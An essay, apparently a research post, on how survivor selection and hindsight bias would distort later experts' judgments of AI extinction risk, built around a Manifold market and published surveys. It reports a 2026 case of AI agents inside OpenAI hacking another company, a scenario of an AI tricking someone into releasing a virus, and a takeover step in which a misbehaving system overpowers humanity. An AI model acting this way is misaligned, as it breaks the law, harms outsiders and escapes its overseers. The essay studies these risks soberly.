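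Bostrom himself has proposed that anthropic conclusions deserve scientific respect only if they hold across a reasonable range of reference classes. He rejects the doomsday argument for failing this test, and Crisford argues that the anthropic shadow fails it too, since it needs one very narrow class. Outside a model with numbered generations, it is unclear who would belong to that class. Observers on another planet might count as living at the same point in history as humans if their planet is 4.5 billion years old, if life on it is 3.7 billion years old, or if they have used language for 100,000 years. A species could easily meet one of these conditions and fail the other two.

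## What panels in surviving worlds would say about AI risk

Jack had a record of eleven generations to study, but experts who look back on AI risk in 2100 will have only one history, in which humanity did not go extinct. In *If humanity survives to 2100, what will experts believe was the correct ...*, a question on the play-money prediction market Manifold, Isaac King asks what level of AI risk those experts will believe people should have assessed in 2023.

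King plans to poll philosophers, AI professionals, superforecasters (people with unusually good records in forecasting tournaments), superintelligences and anyone else who could reasonably count as an expert. He will ask what probability it was correct in 2023 to give to smarter-than-human AI making humanity extinct, or leaving it with a fate worse than extinction, before 2075. Humanity includes any non-biological successors that people chose to become. The market price was 38% at one point. If the market pays in proportion to the poll's answer, as the question implies, that price is a forecast of the experts' answer and not of extinction.

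Martin Randall asked what should happen if King is dead by 2100. King answered that whoever is in charge by then should run the poll as he would have. A commenter predicted that hindsight bias would be "enormous". Someone also objected that if advanced AI always leads to doom, any world that avoided doom never built it, so only biased humans would be left to answer. The reply was that few people accept this premise, and that people have estimated the risk of the Cuban missile crisis without enormous hindsight bias. That example is not very comforting, because the people who managed the crisis disagreed so widely, but it does show that survivors can give high estimates.

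The definition also doesn't quite match the cases in which a poll would be impossible. A fate worse than extinction might leave somebody able to answer a poll, and a catastrophe in 2080 would prevent the poll without counting as the event. It is simpler to assume that only extinction before the deadline can stop the panel from meeting.

### The average over surviving worlds

In 50 of 100 imagined futures, AI systems are fairly easy to control, and the chance of extinction is 2%. In the other 50, they are hard to control, and the chance is 60%. The average over all 100 is 31%.

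About 49 of the safer worlds survive, but only 20 of the dangerous ones do. Suppose every surviving world convenes a panel that works out the risk in its own world exactly. Then 49 panels report 2% and 20 report 60%. The average of the 69 reports is 18.8%, about 12 percentage points below the average over all the worlds.

The same calculation works for any spread of risks. Let r be the chance of extinction in a given world, with mean μ and variance σ² across all possible worlds. A world with chance r survives with probability 1 − r, so the average report from surviving worlds is

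average of r(1 − r) / average of (1 − r).

The denominator is 1 − μ. The average of r² is μ² + σ², so the numerator is μ − μ² − σ², and the whole expression simplifies to

μ − σ²/(1 − μ).

In the example, each kind of world lies 29 points from the mean, so σ² is 0.0841. Dividing that by 0.69 gives the drop of 12.2 points.

By the same formula, the single judge discussed earlier should lower her estimate from 31% to 18.8% if she learns only that her world survived. The panels in the example know more than she does, because each has found out which kind of world it is in.

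None of the 69 panels has made a mistake. The shortfall arises because the other 31 worlds, 30 of them dangerous, have no panel. A panel could not correct for this by raising its answer, because it would then be wrong about its own world. People today need to correct for it if they want to use a forecast of the panel's answer as an estimate of the risk.

They could make it if they had a forecast of the whole range of answers. Each report has to count for more the less likely its world was to survive, which gives

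1 − μ = 1 / (average of 1/(1 − r) over surviving worlds).

With 49 panels reporting a 2% risk and 20 reporting 60%, the average of 1/(1 − r) is about 1.45. Its reciprocal, 0.69, is the original chance of survival, so the original risk was 31%. The method fails if extinction was certain in some worlds, since those worlds leave no reports to reweight. It also needs each panel's answer, whereas the single price in King's market gives at most the average.

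Selection has a large effect only when some of the possible worlds were very dangerous. If the risk was small everywhere, say 0.1% in half the worlds and 5% in the other half, the average is 2.55% over all worlds and 2.49% over surviving worlds.

The objection about doom describes an extreme case. If extinction was certain in half the worlds and impossible in the rest, the average risk was 50%, but every surviving panel would correctly report zero. However, a world that never built advanced AI may still have faced some risk of extinction. It might have been within a year of building advanced AI when an unrelated war stopped the work. A panel that knew this could report a high risk.

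### What the panel is asked

The panels in this example report chances, but King asks for the warranted probability, which is the one it was *correct to assign* in 2023.

The papers, test results and arguments that existed in 2023 are the same in every possible future, whether humanity later thrived or died out. If that evidence supported an even split between the two kinds of world, it supported a risk estimate of 31%, and an ideal panel should give that estimate in whichever future it meets. Removing some of the worlds therefore doesn't change the panels' answer.

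Real panels may not separate the two questions. A panel that has discovered AI was easy to control will probably think the signs were already there in 2023. Hedden argues that some shift of this kind can be reasonable. Suppose each panel moves its estimate a quarter of the way from 31% towards the chance in its own world. Panels in the safer worlds then say about 24%, those in the dangerous worlds say about 38%, and the average report is 28%. Selection now lowers the average by 3 points instead of 12.

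The panels' answers also depend on the date at which they judge the risk. If nothing had yet settled how AI would develop in 2023, every world might have faced the same 31% chance then. Suppose that by 2040 the decisions of companies and governments have moved the chance to 2% in half the worlds and 60% in the other half. Panels that judge the chance as it stood in 2023 all say 31%, while panels that judge it as it stood in 2040 average 18.8%. In general, the later the date, the more the risk differs between worlds and the larger the selection effect.

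Even specialists can easily lose track of which question people are answering. The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the 2022 tournament, now runs a three-year survey called the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). According to the discussion of its *Introducing LEAP*, the institute revised its report after finding an error about a question with a "metaprediction framing". A metaprediction is a forecast of what other people will say. King's traders answer an even less direct question, since they forecast what later experts will think earlier people should have believed.

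*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) recommends reciprocal scoring, in which forecasters predict each other's judgments, when nobody can check the forecast itself. This avoids the selection effect because all the judges are alive now, so scoring doesn't depend on the world surviving. But the other judges know no more about 2100 than the forecaster does, whereas King's panel should know a great deal more.

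### Adding hindsight bias

Panels may also misjudge the chance of extinction in their own world. If knowing that their world survived led panels to divide the odds of extinction by 1.96, Fischhoff's average odds factor, those that should say 2% would say about 1%, and those that should say 60% would say about 43%.

The table compares this with selection in both examples. It also includes the smaller factor of 1.4, which better fits the later research on hindsight bias.

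| | Chance of 2% or 60% | Chance of 0.1% or 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Average over all worlds | 31% | 2.55% |
| Correct reports, surviving worlds only | 18.8% | 2.49% |
| Those reports with odds divided by 1.4 | 16.0% | 1.80% |
| Those reports with odds divided by 1.96 | 13.3% | 1.30% |

Selection lowers the average more than the bias does when the risk may have been very high, but less when the risk is small. In the second example, selection removes only 0.06 points, while a bias of the size Fischhoff found would remove 1.2 points, cutting the panels' answers almost in half.

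The two lower rows may greatly overstate the bias, because Fischhoff's factor describes outcomes that happened, and the evidence of bias is much weaker for unlikely outcomes that did not happen.

Applying one factor everywhere also leaves out differences in how surprised people would be to have survived. In the first example, 4.8 of the 5.5 points that the larger factor removes come from the 20 dangerous worlds. People there survived a 60% chance of extinction, and many would presumably be amazed to be alive. Hindsight bias tends to shrink or reverse when surprise persists, so panels in these worlds may be the least inclined to lower their estimates, even though they have the most room to do so.

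### Trying the formula on published estimates

Nobody knows how the chance of an AI catastrophe varies across possible worlds, and the spread of expert opinion may be a poor substitute. The *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* reports estimates from 59 people who attended a meeting on existential security in February 2026. Their mean estimate of the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100 was 34.1%, and the median was 25%. The answers ranged from 5% to 95%, with a standard deviation of 24.2 percentage points.

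If each answer were the true chance in one of 59 equally likely worlds, correct panels in the surviving worlds would report

34.1% − (0.242² / 0.659) = 25.2%.

That is a drop of almost 9 points. However, the formula treats the spread of opinions as a spread of chances, and this may be wrong. The respondents might all agree about which worlds are possible and disagree only about what the evidence supports. Or someone who answered 25% might mean that there is a one in four chance that catastrophe is certain and a three in four chance that it is impossible. If everybody meant their answer this way, the panels in surviving worlds would all correctly report zero. A mean of 34.1% is therefore compatible with any average report from those panels between zero and 34.1%, and a survey that collects one number per person cannot narrow the range.

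The question does not quite fit either, because it covered every cause of extinction, not just AI, and because permanent disempowerment could leave plenty of people alive to sit on a panel. One respondent put the chance of extinction itself below 10% but thought disempowerment a significant possibility. On that view, most of the risk comes from outcomes in which a panel could still meet, though people without power might find it hard to organise an honest one.

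A more suitable spread comes from *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, an essay-contest entry that models the chance itself. It treats catastrophe from an out-of-control AI as the last of six steps, all of which must happen. The steps include safe systems being harder to build than dangerous ones that look attractive, and a misbehaving system gaining enough power to overcome humanity. Forty-two people interested in AI risk estimated the probability of each step, and the product of the average estimates is 18.7%.

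The essay then replaces the averages with random draws. A simulation picks one person's answer for the first step, another's for the second and so on, and multiplies the six together. It does this 5,000 times, and each result is the risk in a world that might be the real one. The risk is below 3% in about half of these worlds and 50% or more in about 5%. Low results are common because a single low answer makes the product low, and the other answers can't make up for it because none can exceed 100%.

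As a rough example of how selection would affect such a spread, suppose that half the worlds have a 1% chance of extinction, 45% have a 14% chance and 5% have a 60% chance. Only the half and the 5% come from the essay; the other figures are illustrative. The average risk is 9.8% across all worlds and 7.9% across surviving worlds. About 55% of the surviving panels would report 1%. Someone who heard from one of them might conclude that people in the 2020s had worried far too much, even though the average risk across all worlds was nearly 10%.

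This model is more useful than a list of opinions, but the spread of risk it produces depends on how it combines the answers. It draws the estimate for each step separately, so one world may combine an optimist's view of building safe systems with a pessimist's view of containing them. If people who are pessimistic about one step tend to be pessimistic about the others for the same underlying reason, worlds with very high or very low risk should be more common than in the simulation, and selection would have a larger effect.

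Selection would hardly matter if the true risk were equally likely to be either of the 2022 tournament's medians, 3% for AI experts and 0.38% for superforecasters. The average of the two is 1.69%, and selection lowers it to 1.67%. But some people in the tournament had far more extreme views. A commenter on the February survey calculated that, excluding seven answers of exactly zero, the 5th percentile was about one in a million and the 95th was 37%. The size of the selection effect depends mostly on how much weight one gives to estimates at the top of that range.

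### What could raise a panel's figure

Survivors may also learn things that make the past look more dangerous. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports a LEAP survey from May and June in which respondents estimated the chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. The median expert gave 62%, the median superforecaster 70%, and members of the public 35%. If the experts and superforecasters are right, most panels will meet in worlds that have had at least one such event.

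An accident can be a good reason to raise an estimate. If the panels in the earlier example cannot tell directly whether their world had a 2% or a 60% chance of extinction, they can use its accident record. They know only that 60% of the safer surviving worlds have had a serious accident, compared with 90% of the dangerous ones. A panel should then put the chance of extinction at 24.0% if its world has had an accident and at 7.4% if it has not.

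The average across these panels is still 18.8%. Accidents raise some panels' estimates, and the absence of accidents lowers others by just enough to compensate. The same is true of near misses, opened archives and any other evidence, provided that the panels weigh it correctly and that present forecasters have the spread of risks right. A forecaster who already expects honest discoveries to raise the estimate should have a higher estimate now.

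That second condition could easily fail. The archives of AI companies could contain bad surprises like the Soviet weapons in Cuba. They could also contain evidence that old systems were much easier to control than their makers feared.

Such discoveries might settle some quite specific questions. According to Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project finds it easy to imagine a smarter AI tricking somebody into building and releasing a deadly virus. Eric Xing, a professor of machine learning with a doctorate in microbiology, thinks the attempt would more likely fail, because everything has to come together in the right order and at the right temperature. Later biologists should be able to say who was right even if no disaster has happened, and their answer would be a better reason to change an estimate than survival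 alone. *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* suggests that the most informative single question is whether people could contain a misbehaving system before it became too powerful, since low-risk and high-risk worlds differ a lot on this step.

Accidents can also change the risk that they reveal. Some forecasters in the institute's survey expected warning events to lead to protective rules before a catastrophe could kill a tenth of humanity. A panel in such a world might exist only because an accident led to such rules, and it would have to decide how lucky that accident was. The chance of extinction was low from the start if a scare was almost certain to come first and almost certain to frighten governments into acting, but high if the first serious failure could just as easily have killed everyone.

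Judges may disagree in this way about incidents that have already happened. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) reports that in the summer of 2026 hundreds of AI agents inside OpenAI hacked into another company to solve a problem. A later panel could call this a near-disaster, because AI agents had already broken the law to reach a goal and more capable ones were coming. Or it could conclude that the system worked, because people discovered the hack and humanity was never in danger. Neither reading is obviously wrong, and which one later panels favor may depend on what AI agents do in the 2030s.

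Error and self-interest could also raise the average across all panels. People who worked on AI safety, and the institutions they leave behind, will have a motive to say that the danger was great and that they averted it. Kennedy had a similar motive after 1962. The companies that built the systems will have a motive to play down the danger, at least if they still face lawsuits. A panel could therefore put the risk too high or too low, depending on which group it mainly hears from.

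Even a true claim that precautions prevented a disaster can confuse a panel. As with the year-2000 repairs, the risk may have been large without the precautions and small with them. King's question is what people should have expected in 2023, so the answer should account for the precautions that were likely at the time, rather than give the risk in a world where nobody took any.

A lesser catastrophe, such as one that killed a tenth of humanity, would reverse much of the earlier argument. Most people would survive, so panels could meet whether or not it happened, and selection would exclude very few worlds. In the worlds where it happened, hindsight bias would raise the panel's estimate of how likely it had been. Experiments have found this bias most reliably when people judge events they know occurred.

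### The forecasts on record

A later panel can look up what people said about AI risk, whatever it thinks about chance or evidence. It will find estimates that differ enormously, partly because people were forecasting different things.

80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* explains that a catastrophe in the 2022 tournament meant the death of at least 10% of the world's population within five years. The experts put the risk of human extinction from any source by 2100 at 6%, and the superforecasters put it at 1%. The superforecasters' median for a catastrophe caused by AI was 2.13%, and the AI experts' was around four times as high, so the two groups disagreed less about catastrophe than about extinction.

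Ordinary AI researchers have given higher figures. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article in the Hungarian business paper Portfolio, describes the fourth survey by the research group AI Impacts, conducted in December 2024 and published in September 2026. Researchers estimated the chance that future AI progress would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median was 10%, up from 5% a year earlier, and the mean was 18.3%. Across three versions of the question, 26% of researchers gave a chance of at least 25%. Only about 10% of those invited replied, and the survey probably under-represents staff at the leading AI companies, who now publish less at the conferences it sampled from.

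The institute's 2026 panel made its forecasts conditional on how fast AI advances. If progress is slow and AI is just a capable assistant by 2030, the median expert gives a 2% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100. If AI can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks by 2030, the median is 10%. The median forecasts for a catastrophe by 2050 are 1% and 5%, respectively.

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic, warning that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. His former colleague Evan Hubinger then put the chance of human extinction from AI within ten years at more than 10%. When asked about a 10% chance within a decade, Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, called it "not an unreasonable estimate" but added that "nobody knows how to estimate it", according to International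 Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026).

| Forecaster | Outcome | Estimate (medians for groups) |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction from AI by 2100 | 0.38% |
| AI experts, 2022 | Extinction from AI by 2100 | 3% |
| AI researchers, late 2024 | Extinction or similar loss of power from AI, no date | 10% |
| AI safety leaders, February 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment from any cause by 2100 | 25% |
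| AI experts, mid-2026 | AI kills over 10% of people within five years, by 2100 | 2% (slow progress) or 10% (rapid progress) |
| Hubinger, September 2026 | Extinction from AI within ten years | Over 10% |

The rising numbers do not show that opinion has risen nearly that much. The only direct comparison over time is between the AI Impacts surveys, where the median doubled in a year. The groups also differ in who joins them. A commenter on the February survey pointed out that people who think AI is harmless seldom become AI safety leaders, and another complained that the organisers had drawn heavily on one circle of like-minded people. An organiser accepted that this was fair for a meeting about existential risk.

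Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that after four months of debate in the 2022 tournament, neither group had materially changed the other's views. They suspect that people looked for evidence to confirm what they already thought, and did so more freely because nobody would soon prove them wrong. A panel in 2100 would be even less likely to be corrected. If its members came from rival schools that had inherited these positions, its average estimate might depend mostly on how many members King invited from each school.

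Manifold's price of 38% is higher than any figure in the table. If traders expect panels to report the warranted probability, they expect later experts to conclude that people in 2023 should have been more worried than most forecasters were. If traders expect panels to report the chance correctly, the price implies even more danger, because lower-risk worlds are more likely to survive and the average risk over all worlds would therefore be above 38%.

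The price is weak evidence because the bets are in play money and nobody can collect until 2100. Karger and Rosenberg's team also found that strong believers in AI risk overestimated other people's long-range forecasts. Traders who make the same mistake could push the price up by assuming that the experts of 2100 will agree with them.
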